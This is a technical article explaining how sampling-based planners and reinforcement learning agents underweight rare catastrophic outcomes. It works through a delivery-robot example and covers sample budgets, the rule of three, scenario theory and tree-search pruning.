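# How sampling-based planners and reinforcement learning agents ignore rare outcomes, and how to correct it

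## How agents learn from samples, and three ways a rare outcome drops out

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building agents, which are programs that take a series of actions and learn from experience which ones lead to good results. In planning, a closely related approach, the agent simulates possible courses of action before choosing one. Engineers use both, often together, in robots, game-playing programs, automated cars and language models that carry out tasks. In most of these systems, the agent judges an action by trying it a limited number of times, for real or in simulation, and averaging the results.

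Learning from samples works well for common outcomes and badly for rare ones. An outcome that happens once in a thousand tries will usually be missing from a batch of a hundred, and an agent that averages the batch will then act as if the outcome could not happen. This is called implicit probability discounting, which means behaving as if an outcome had zero or reduced probability because of how the agent computes values, rather than because someone chose that rule.

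### States, actions and returns

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, meaning everything that affects what can happen next. For a robot, that might be its own position and the positions of people nearby. The agent then takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has defined to represent how good or bad that step was. The agent's policy is how it chooses an action in each state.

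What the agent cares about is the return, the total reward from now until the end of the run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here T is the final step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The discount depends only on delay, so a disaster on the next step enters the return at full weight, however improbable it was.

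An action's return can vary from run to run, so agents usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of the possible returns, each multiplied by its probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Designers can rarely compute that expectation exactly. They would need the probability of every next state after every action, and as Murphy notes, they usually do not know these probabilities. Even when they do, there are too many possible futures to add up. If ten things can happen at each step, a run of twenty steps has 10^20 possible futures.

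To estimate a value from samples, the agent runs the policy n times from the same starting state and averages the n returns. Each run, real or simulated, is called a rollout, and n is the sample budget. To choose between actions, the agent computes an average for each one and takes the action with the highest. The justification is the law of large numbers. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, the average converges on the true value as the number of rollouts grows. The law doesn't guarantee that the average will be close after a hundred rollouts, which may be all the agent has time for.

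### The shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The shortcut earns 1, but with probability 0.001 it causes a collision costing 10,000. The slow route earns 0. The true value of the shortcut is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −9.001

An agent that maximizes expected value therefore takes the slow route, which is better by a wide margin. The shortcut would be worth taking only if the penalty for a collision were less than 999, or if collisions happened less than about once in 10,000 trips.

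If the robot runs 100 rollouts of the shortcut, the chance that none of them contains a collision, the miss probability (1−p)^n, is about 90%. In those cases every rollout earns 1, so the average is 1 and the robot takes the shortcut. In most of the remaining cases, one rollout contains a collision and the average is −99.01. The estimate is never close to the true value of −9.001. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions would approach the true value, but the robot bases each decision on a single estimate.

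*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes the same problem at a much larger scale. A self-driving car company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. Any car that causes accidents more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, and the company should not deploy it. To be reasonably confident that a car is safer than that, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. The paper notes that sampling converges quickly when returns stay within a narrow range, but here the return from an accident is enormously far from the rest.

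Rarity alone does not make an outcome a problem. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) counts improbable events as a rare event set only if leaving them out changes the value estimate substantially. Its examples include a failed link in a computer network and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. In the paper's model, the event is equally likely whichever action the agent takes in a given state, so an agent that misses it mostly misjudges how good its situation is. Missing the collision in the shortcut example is worse, because only one of the two actions carries the risk and the agent ends up choosing the wrong one.

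### Three ways the collision can vanish

**It is never sampled.** In the case just described, the rollouts could have contained a collision but happened not to. More samples help, and with enough of them a collision is practically certain to appear, but the number needed can be very large. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling and then tested them from random starting positions. Across five agents, the median number of test episodes needed to find a single fall was about 110,000. Someone who ran 10,000 episodes of the median agent would have had roughly a 90% chance of seeing no fall, and might have concluded that it didn't fall. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study events in language models with probabilities as low as one in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computation.

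**Truncation removes the rare outcome before sampling starts.** Suppose the engineer who wrote the robot's simulator made it run faster by dropping every event with a probability below 1 in 100 and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The shortcut then earns 1 every time, so the average is 1 after a hundred rollouts or a million. More samples only make the wrong answer look better supported. Text generators often discard unlikely words in much the same way. A world model (a learned model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action) can also leave out collisions if its training data contained none, even though nobody removed them.

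*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could repair a gap in the example cases a model had been trained on. When all the high-risk cases were removed, the model never produced the emergency-treatment action, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempt to build on. When 30% of the high-risk cases were kept, the action appeared in 21% of sampled attempts. The samples lacked a good action rather than a bad outcome, but the arithmetic is the same, since zero probability times any number of samples is still zero. An average can also hide the problem. A model trained on too few high-risk cases had an overall value of +0.337, which looked fine, but a value of −0.285 on the high-risk cases.

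**The outcome is sampled, but the learning rule shrinks it.** Engineers often limit rewards to a fixed range because very large numbers can make training unstable. If the robot's learning rule clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision counts as −1 instead of −10,000, and the shortcut's value becomes 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.998. More samples bring the estimate closer to 0.998, which reinforces the wrong choice. Any cap on the loss below 999 leads to the same choice. This fault is easy to miss in an audit because the logs contain all the collisions, at about the right frequency.

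An agent can have more than one of these faults at once. If the rule also clips rewards, the robot will keep taking the shortcut even with 10,000 rollouts, although an engineer who found about ten collisions among them might reasonably think the problem was solved.

This differs from explicit probability discounting, in which somebody decides to ignore small probabilities. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* defends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. A deliberate rule has a threshold that people can inspect and dispute. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. Under that threshold, a 1-in-1,000 collision would still count in full, whereas the robot with 100 rollouts usually ignores it.

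### Planning and training

It matters a good deal when the agent draws its samples. In planning, as the word is used from here on, it draws them afresh for each decision, picks an action and throws them away. In training, the samples shape a policy that the agent then reuses. (Terms vary in the literature. Murphy separates decision-time planning from background planning, and the second, which uses simulated experience to improve a stored policy, counts as training here.)

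Suppose the planning robot makes 1,000 trips, running 100 fresh rollouts for each decision. Because each trip is a new draw, it takes the shortcut about 905 times, avoids it about 95 times for no reason an observer could see, and causes 0.9 real collisions on average. A real collision doesn't affect later plans unless someone updates the simulator. The robot's records may not help much either, because tree search, the planning method behind game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, typically stores only an average for each action. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner that keeps only averages cannot distinguish a sure return of 5 from a coin flip between 10 and 0, since both average 5.

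Now suppose the robot learns a policy from 100 rollouts of the shortcut and keeps it. The chance that the rollouts miss the collision is still 90%, but if they do, the robot repeats the mistake on all 1,000 trips. If the manufacturer copies the policy to a fleet, every robot ignores the same risk. However, training can pool far more rollouts than a planner could run between decisions. The humanoids in the falling experiment, for example, trained for 300,000 episodes.

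Those rollouts feed many small updates, though, and each update uses only a handful of them. The training signal at each step is an average over n samples. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this signal is correct on average, but when only a tiny fraction of the samples carry the relevant information, it varies so much between steps that it can push learning in the wrong direction.

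Many current methods for training language models compare each attempt's return with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. The difference, called the advantage, sets the size and direction of the policy update. If a group has eight shortcut attempts and eight slow ones, there is more than a 99% chance that it contains no collision. The average return is then 0.5, and every shortcut attempt gets an advantage of +0.5. So nearly every update pushes the robot toward the shortcut, and only the occasional group with a collision can correct this.

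Training also has a feedback loop that planning lacks, because the policy determines which samples come next. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this loop in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models that played text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed a couple of times, it is better to switch to a hammer. If the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. When the example games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, the models did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. Training instead removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given to the hammer.

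These models missed a rare success, which is not quite the same as missing a rare catastrophe, since an agent that keeps taking the shortcut keeps getting chances to see the catastrophe. Still, the experiment is good evidence on whether more samples help. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, so in this case training had missed the outcome because it had not sampled it often enough. The best predictor of learning the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one success with the new action, and about 35 such groups gave even odds.

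Many systems combine planning with training, for instance by using a learned value estimate for the part of the future that the search doesn't reach. If training missed a collision in that part, every new plan will leave it out too, no matter how many rollouts the planner runs.

This suggests an order of work for anyone auditing an agent. The first step is to trace the rare outcome through the sampling, the search, the learning rule and the world model to find where it disappears or shrinks. The second is to state the rule that the agent in effect follows as a result, such as "ignore anything rarer than 1 in 100" or "no loss counts for more than 1". The third is to measure how often the failure really happens, which usually takes a cleverer method than running the agent and waiting. Correcting the agent comes last because the remedy depends on the fault. A tenfold sample budget may help a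 robot that never sampled the collision, but it won't help one that clips the collision's loss.

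## Working out which rare outcomes a sample budget can detect

Whether more rollouts would help a robot that has never sampled a collision depends on the collision's probability p and the number of rollouts n. One rollout avoids the collision with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n avoid it is

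$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The approximation works for small p, where the miss probability depends on np, the expected number of collisions in n samples. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, np is 0.1 and the miss probability is 90.5%. The miss probability falls to about 37% when np is 1 and to 5% when np is 3.

Someone who knows only the budget can solve the formula for the probability instead. An outcome has at least a 50% chance of appearing in n rollouts only if its probability is above roughly 0.7/n. For 100 rollouts, that threshold is 0.7%, seven times the collision's actual probability.

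### Why the average is usually too high

These are the results the robot can get from 100 rollouts of the shortcut, whose true value is −9.001:

| Collisions in the batch | Chance | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.48% | 1 |
| 1 | 9.06% | −99.01 |
| 2 or more | 0.46% | −199.02 or lower |

Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average exactly −9.001, as unbiased estimates should. But about nine times in ten the estimate is too high by 10, and the rest of the time it is too low by at least 90.

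The imbalance shrinks as the budget grows. With 693 rollouts, there is a 50% chance of missing the collision. With 1,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no collisions, which gives an estimate of 1; a 37% chance of seeing exactly one, which gives the correct estimate; and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which gives an estimate of −19 or lower.

The usual error bars can't show that a sample has missed a rare outcome. Engineers estimate the uncertainty of an average from the spread of the samples, so when all 100 rollouts return 1, the calculated standard error is zero, although the true one is about 32. If one collision appears, the calculated standard error jumps to 100, about three times too large. Nearly all of this noise comes from the rare event. Frank and colleagues make the same point in their analysis of value estimates. Only about εN of N observed transitions enter the rare states,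 where ε is the rare event's probability, so they treat the error from the rest of the problem as negligible by comparison.

### How many samples are enough

That depends on what the samples are for. To have a 95% chance of seeing the collision at least once, the robot needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is 2,995 rollouts when p = 0.001. This is the right number for someone who wants to know whether a test would have exposed the problem at all. It's a poor basis for estimating how often collisions happen, since a batch of 2,995 could easily contain one collision or six.

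Measuring the rate takes far more. The standard error of the observed collision rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Setting this to 10% gives n = 99,900, enough for about 100 collisions. Even then, roughly a third of such estimates would be off by more than 10%. To be within 10% about 95% of the time, the robot would need around 384,000 rollouts. An engineer needs this kind of precision to tell whether a software change has reduced collisions by a fifth, say. (Importance sampling can cut the number a great deal by making collisions more frequent in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards.)

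The robot can choose correctly between the two routes without an accurate value for the shortcut, as long as its estimate has the correct sign. In a batch of up to 10,000 rollouts, a single collision makes the average negative, so the 2,995 rollouts that give a 95% chance of seeing a collision also give a 95% chance of choosing correctly.

Most problems don't allow such a neat calculation, and engineers fall back on general inequalities. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible returns, R. If Δ is the gap between the two actions' true values and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly, it is enough to have

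$$n \ge \frac{R^2}{2\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the returns, σ²:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}+\frac{2R}{3\Delta}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Both formulas apply to this case, where the robot already knows that the slow route earns 0. The table gives the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of choosing correctly, first for the original shortcut and then for one where the collision penalty is 100 times as large and collisions are 100 times as rare. Both shortcuts have a true value of about −9.

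| Method | Loss 10,000, p = 0.001 | Loss 1,000,000, p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 2,995 | 299,572 |
| Bernstein | about 9,600 | about 960,000 |
| Hoeffding | about 1.8 million | about 18 billion |

The number of samples Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of the loss because the inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when half of all trips end in a collision. Bernstein's inequality accounts for how rarely the large loss occurs, so its requirement grows only in proportion to the loss, as the exact number does. However, it requires the variance, which a robot that has seen no collisions would estimate as zero. Some versions of Bernstein's inequality can safely use the observed variance, but they still need the range, so an engineer must state in advance how bad the worst outcome could be.

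If the collision's probability stays at 0.001, increasing its loss also widens the gap between the routes' values, so a larger loss doesn't always make the choice harder. The choice is hard when the two values are close. Suppose the collision's loss is only 1,100, so that the shortcut's true value is −0.101. One collision in 2,995 rollouts is no longer enough to make the shortcut look worse, and the robot would choose wrongly about 42% of the time. It would need roughly 320,000 rollouts to be right 95% of the time, although a wrong choice would also do much less harm here.

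### What a clean test establishes

An auditor often has a test with no failures in it and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in a medical article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" It comes from the miss probability. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test, so one looks for the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

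$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this approximation for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest, so the smallest series gave almost no evidence that these outcomes are rare.

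By the rule of three, a hundred rollouts of the shortcut without a collision give an upper bound of about 3% on the collision rate. At that rate, the shortcut's expected value would be about −299. The shortcut is worth taking only if collisions happen less than about once in 10,000 trips, so the robot would need around 30,000 rollouts without a collision to justify taking it.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. People often misread it as the probability that this particular robot's rate is below 3/n, but that probability also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand.

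The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the rate, which shouldn't be used as an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a dye used in medical imaging. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one has reacted. The rule puts the new dye's risk at no more than 1.8%. A hospital that used 1.8% as its estimate would conclude that the new dye was 12 times as dangerous as the old one, even though no patient had reacted to it. An estimate of zero would be just as unreasonable. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible risk seemed before the test. If the new dye was expected to be about as risky as the old one, and 95% likely to be less than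 five times as risky, the estimate after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.022%.

Using the upper limit as the actual rate can backfire, even though it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the test's false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. Using that figure as the actual rate gives her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, because overstating the risk of a false alarm makes the illness look less likely. The paper's best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives her a 5.3% chance.

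*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the caution also builds up when an auditor adds several limits together. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 trips for ten kinds of accident and finds none. Adding the ten separate limits of 3 in 1,000 gives a combined limit of 3%. But no trip had an accident of any of the ten kinds, so the auditor can apply the rule directly to the combined rate and limit it to 0.3%.

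The rule covers only the situations that the test drew from, so clean rollouts in a simulator that cannot produce a collision are not evidence that collisions are rare. The rollouts must also be independent, because a thousand runs that differ only in the color of the parked cars may provide little more evidence than a single run.

### When the policy was tuned on the same scenarios

The rule of three is also valid only if the policy was fixed before the test. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 candidate policies on the same 300 simulated trips, and each would collide on 2% of all trips. Each candidate has a 0.23% chance of completing the 300 trips without a collision. If the candidates fail in unrelated situations, two or three of the thousand will probably do so. If the engineer keeps one of these and applies the rule of three, the upper bound on its collision rate will be 1%, although the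 true rate is 2%.

Control engineers have worked out how to correct for this in what they call the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, helped to found. A scenario is one random draw of everything the designer is unsure about, such as the weather and the movements of pedestrians. The designer draws N scenarios and picks the best design that meets a requirement, such as avoiding a collision, in all of them. The violation probability V is the chance that this design fails the requirement in a new scenario. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for a design with d adjustable numbers,

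$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

With one adjustable number, the right-hand side is (1 − ε)^N, which is the miss probability. With d adjustable numbers, it is the chance of seeing fewer than d failures in N trials when the failure rate is ε. A design with ten tuned numbers and no failures in N trials therefore gets the same guarantee as a fixed design that failed nine times in N trials. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 15.7/N, compared with 3/N under the rule of three.

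The reason is that only a few scenarios determine the result. Campi and Garatti call a scenario a support constraint if removing it would change the chosen design, and at most d scenarios can be support constraints. Removing the others would leave the design unchanged, so they act somewhat like a fresh test.

For ten adjustable numbers, a limit ε of 0.001 on the violation probability and a chance of no more than 1 in 100,000 that the guarantee is wrong, the formula requires 29,513 scenarios. A policy fixed in advance would need 11,508 trials without a violation for the same guarantee. The number of scenarios is large mostly because ε is small. Requiring near certainty adds much less, because the confidence level enters the formula only through a logarithm (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009, *The scenario approach for systems and control design*). Even 29,513 scenarios wouldn't justify the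 shortcut, because a collision rate of 1 in 1,000 is already high enough to make it a bad choice. Getting the limit below 1 in 10,000 would take about ten times as many scenarios.

The theorem covers only convex problems, in which, roughly speaking, a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. This excludes neural network policies. In a non-convex problem, every scenario can be a support constraint, however few numbers the designer adjusts. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, therefore calculate the guarantee after the decision is made. They find a small subset of the scenarios that leads to the same decision as the full set, and base the guarantee on its size. With 1,000 scenarios and a one-in-a-million chance of error, a subset of 6 limits the violation probability to 5.4%, and a subset of 11 to 7.7%.

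The simplest way to find the subset is to remove scenarios one at a time and re-solve the problem each time. This can be practical for a controller with a few settings, and software such as the *Scen-Opt* (2026) toolbox now does the calculation for convex problems, but a large neural network would need thousands of training runs. The subset could also be large. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, note that in general it can include every scenario, which leaves no guarantee, and that designers therefore can't work out beforehand how many scenarios they need.

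For most learned policies, it is easier to finish training, freeze the policy and test it on new scenarios. The rule of three then applies again. If the policy fails, the engineer can train another and repeat the process. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, analyzes this cycle for convex problems and finds that it can work well with fewer design scenarios per round. If each round has a 60% chance of producing a good enough design and the check is perfect, the engineer will almost certainly find one within 23 rounds.

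Real tests sometimes pass bad policies, so repeating them brings back the selection problem in a milder form. If a test passes a bad policy 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten bad policies passes is 40%, even when each is tested on new scenarios. An engineer who expects several rounds of testing should therefore make each test stricter. Reusing old test scenarios is worse, because the engineer ends up tuning the policy to them.

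### Many catastrophes that are each very rare

Now suppose that instead of one kind of collision, the shortcut has 1,000 kinds of catastrophe, each with probability 0.00001, and that at most one can happen per trip. The chance that a trip ends in some catastrophe is then 1%. A test of 299 rollouts has a 95% chance of containing at least one catastrophe, so even a small test would probably show that the shortcut is dangerous. To have the same chance of seeing one particular kind, the robot would need 299,572 rollouts.

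This makes the problem easy to notice but slow to fix. In 10,000 rollouts, the robot will have on average about 100 catastrophes of about 95 different kinds, most of them seen only once. If the engineers perfectly fix every kind they have seen, about 905 kinds remain, and the catastrophe rate falls only from 1% to about 0.9%. If a single kind accounted for the whole 1%, the same process would remove the danger.

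Dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of rollouts gives the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen. In this example, about 90 kinds would appear once in 10,000 rollouts, which gives 0.9%, close to the true figure. An auditor can calculate this from an ordinary failure log if someone has sorted the failures into sensible kinds. If most of the kinds in the log appear only once, fixing them one by one will not help much.

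Learning has the same difficulty. If the robot updates its policy after every 1,000 rollouts, each update will contain about ten catastrophes, but any given kind will appear in only about one update in 100. A model that predicts what will happen next can also leave out a kind entirely and underestimate its probability by only 0.00001, which would barely affect the model's average accuracy. Liu and Feng describe this problem in predicting the behavior of other road users, where dangerous actions may have a probability of about one in a million and a small absolute error could be fatal. They add that exaggerating these probabilities makes the car too cautious.

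This problem is less severe when the different kinds of collision have more in common. A robot that learns to stop for anything in its path may avoid hundreds of kinds after seeing a few dozen. If each kind needs its own response, the robot would need about 990,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing every kind at least once, and about 38 million for a 95% chance of measuring any given kind's probability to within 10%.

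## Checking what a search tree leaves out

The sample sizes above assume that every rollout is a fresh trial of the shortcut. A planner that looks several steps ahead has to divide its rollouts among many sequences of actions, and only some of those reach the shortcut. The usual way to divide them is Monte Carlo tree search, which stores possible futures as a tree. Each node is a state, and the branches leaving it are the actions available there. The planner repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

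1. Selection: starting from the current state, it walks down the tree, picking an action at each node. If an action's result is uncertain, the simulator draws the next state at random.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a state that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node for it.
3. Simulation: it continues from the new node to the end of the run with a simple policy, often random actions. Many newer systems ask a neural network to estimate the remaining return instead.
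4. Backup: it adds the return to the running average of every action on the path and raises each visit count by one.

Most planners select actions with a rule called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". As Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, set it out, the planner in state s picks the action a with the highest value of

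$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Q(s,a) is the action's average return so far, n(s) is the number of visits to the state, and n(s,a) is the number of times the planner has tried the action there. The first term favors actions with high average returns, and the second favors actions the planner has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. When time runs out, the planner takes the action at the top of the tree with the highest average return.

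### Counting visits where the event can happen

If a collision can happen at only one node, the n in the miss probability is the number of visits to that node. Suppose the robot runs 10,000 simulations with five possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of three actions reaches the shortcut. There are 125 sequences of three actions, so each gets 80 simulations if they are spread evenly. The chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 collision is then 92%, compared with about 0.005% if all 10,000 simulations had taken the shortcut.

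UCT visits better-looking actions more often. If it gives half its visits to the best-looking action at each step and divides the rest equally among the others, the sequence of best-looking actions gets 1,250 visits, and a sequence with none of them gets about 20. This helps somewhat, because the planner samples a good-looking shortcut more often and has more chances to find a collision. But even with 1,250 visits, the probability of missing the collision is 29%.

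Replanning also helps, because by the time the robot reaches the shortcut's entrance, the shortcut is the first step of a new search and gets far more visits. A collision missing from deep in the earlier tree therefore matters most when the robot has to commit early, for example by entering a one-way street. An auditor should find the last point at which the agent could still avoid the accident and count the visits from there.

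### Chance outcomes that never enter the tree

Even when a planner visits the right node, it may not sample the next outcome afresh. Several planners limit how many different outcomes they store, because a tree with every possible outcome would be too large.

Sparse sampling, introduced by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, draws a fixed number C of outcomes for each action at each node. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) gives the tree's size as on the order of (A × C)^D nodes, for A actions and a depth of D. With five actions, ten outcomes per action and a depth of three, that is 125,000 nodes. A 95% chance of drawing the collision at a given node would require a C of 2,995, which would increase the tree to about 3.4 trillion nodes.

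With a small C, the planner can draw a collision and still ignore it. Suppose the shortcut is again the third step. The first two steps then lead to 100 copies of the decision whether to take it, each with its own ten draws. The planner chooses separately at each copy. If only one copy's draws include a collision, the planner takes the slow route there, for a value of 0, and the shortcut at the other 99, for a value of 1. The average is 0.99, although the best the robot can really do is 0.

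Progressive widening lets the number of stored outcomes grow with the number of visits. After N visits, an action may have at most kN^α different outcomes, where k and α are constants and α is less than 1. Once an action reaches this limit, the planner returns to a stored outcome instead of drawing a new one from the simulator. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, 10,000 visits allow 100 outcomes. If the simulator's output includes the robot's exact position, nearly every draw counts as a different outcome, so the planner makes only about 100 draws. The chance of missing a collision with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is then about 90%, compared with 0.005% if every visit were a new draw. The number of new draws is therefore the figure to check in the logs. The planner can also overestimate the danger. If the collision is one of only nine stored outcomes, the planner may return to it on one visit in nine,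 about a hundred times too often.

DESPOT, a planner by Ye and colleagues, draws K scenarios in advance and searches for a policy that does well across all of them. Each scenario is a starting state plus a sequence of random numbers that determines every later chance event. The method has controlled a driverless golf cart among pedestrians, and K = 500 was enough for some very large problems. But with 500 scenarios, there is a 61% chance that none contains the collision, and searching the same tree for longer won't change that. Nodes deeper in the tree also have fewer scenarios. If the robot makes two observations before the shortcut, each with five equally likely results, only about 20 scenarios are left at each node.

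Because the search picks whichever policy does best on these K scenarios, it can overfit to them, as the engineer who tuned policies on 300 trips did. DESPOT counters this by penalizing larger policies. That discourages elaborate plans that exploit lucky draws, but it's little help with the shortcut, since "take the shortcut" is no more complicated than "take the slow route". (IS-DESPOT, a variant that appears later, draws dangerous scenarios more often.)

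Still, planning for all the scenarios together is much better than planning for each one alone, as an older method called hindsight optimization does. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to drive to a junction where it can take the slow route or the shortcut, and the shortcut leads to a collision in one of 1,000 scenarios. Hindsight optimization plans the slow route for that scenario and the shortcut for the other 999, so it values the junction at 0.999. In effect, it assumes the robot will know at the junction whether the shortcut leads to a collision. Ye and colleagues point out that such a method optimizes an upper bound on the value instead of the value itself.

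Rare hidden facts can be lost even before the search begins. When an agent can't observe everything, DESPOT and a similar planner called POMCP represent its beliefs as a set of sampled states. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a child is standing behind a parked van, 500 sampled states will usually contain no child, and searching from those states can't find one.

### Planning for the most likely outcome

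A more drastic simplification is determinization, which replaces actions that have uncertain outcomes with deterministic ones so that a fast ordinary planner can solve the problem. FF-Replan, by Yoon, Fern and Givan, used this method to win the 2004 international competition for planning under uncertainty. One version assumes that each action will have its most likely outcome, and makes a new plan from the current state if something else happens.

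This works well if the agent can recover from surprises. But however long the robot's planner ran, it would value the shortcut at 1, and it would replan only after the collision. A second version keeps every outcome but treats each as a separate action that the planner can choose, so the robot's planner would choose the outcome in which the robot arrives safely.

In 2014, Pineda and Zilberstein proposed a compromise called reduced models. The designer marks one or more outcomes of each action as primary, and the planner considers only futures with at most k other outcomes, called exceptions. With k = 0 and a single primary outcome for each action, this is determinization. With k = 1, the robot would take full account of the collision and choose the slow route, but it would still miss an accident that needs two exceptions. If the brakes fail on 1 trip in 50 and someone then steps out in 1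 of 20 such cases, the accident also has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the model assigns it zero probability.

The designer can also make the collision a primary outcome, even though it is unlikely. That is usually the better fix when someone already knows which outcomes are dangerous.

### How much damage pruning can do

When a planner deliberately drops outcomes, their total probability δ puts a limit on the error. Suppose it removes them and scales up the rest, so that its estimate is the average value of the outcomes it kept. The true value is

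$$V = (1-\delta)V_{\text{kept}} + \delta V_{\text{pruned}}$$

and the error is therefore

$$|V_{\text{kept}} - V| = \delta\,|V_{\text{kept}} - V_{\text{pruned}}| \le \delta\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$$

where Vmax and Vmin are the best and worst possible returns. For the shortcut, δ is 0.001 and the range is 10,001, so the error is at most 10.001. That is exactly the error the robot makes when it values the shortcut at 1 instead of −9.001. To keep the error below 0.5, the simulator could prune no more than about 1 part in 20,000.

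The δ in this formula is the total probability removed, which can be much larger than the threshold for removing any one outcome. A simulator that drops every outcome rarer than 1 in 100 could drop 50 outcomes with a probability of 0.009 each, or 45% of the total probability. The loss also accumulates over time, so a simulator that removes 1% of the probability at each of 20 steps removes about 18% in total.

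A cautious planner can keep the missing probability and assume the worst about it:

$$V_{\text{low}} = (1-\delta)V_{\text{kept}} + \delta V_{\min}$$

The true value is never below V_low. For the shortcut, V_low is −9.001, which equals the true value because the pruned outcome was the worst one. If the planner picks the action with the highest V_low, the average result will be at least that high.

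This guarantee doesn't ensure the best choice. Suppose the simulator also prunes outcomes with a total probability of 0.001 from the slow route, and all of them are harmless delays. The slow route's lower limit is −10, so the robot takes the shortcut. The robot can detect the problem by also computing each action's best case, with the pruned outcomes valued at Vmax. The shortcut's value then lies between −9.001 and 1, and the slow route's between −10 and 0.001. Because the ranges overlap, the planner has pruned too much to tell which route is better and should restore some outcomes.

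Adding a penalty for missing outcomes can also make a robot too cautious. If the simulator prunes outcomes with a total probability of 0.001 at each of 20 steps, the penalty is about 198, and a robot that can earn 0 by staying in the depot will never leave it. A better rule prunes an outcome only when its probability multiplied by the worst loss it could lead to is small. This keeps the collision in the tree but discards many delays that are more likely.

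### Good actions that look bad at first

Tree search can also fail badly when nothing is random. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2014) construct a tree in which the planner can stop or continue at each step. In a tree 20 steps deep, stopping at once earns 0.95, stopping one step later earns 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end earns 1. Because the reward for stopping falls steadily over the first few steps, UCT keeps choosing to stop at once.

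UCT eventually finds the best path, but the time it needs grows as 19 nested exponentials. Even a variant that explores more needs at least 10^156,837 simulations. UCT's exploration term treats an action's returns as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but they depend on choices further down the tree that the search hasn't yet got right.

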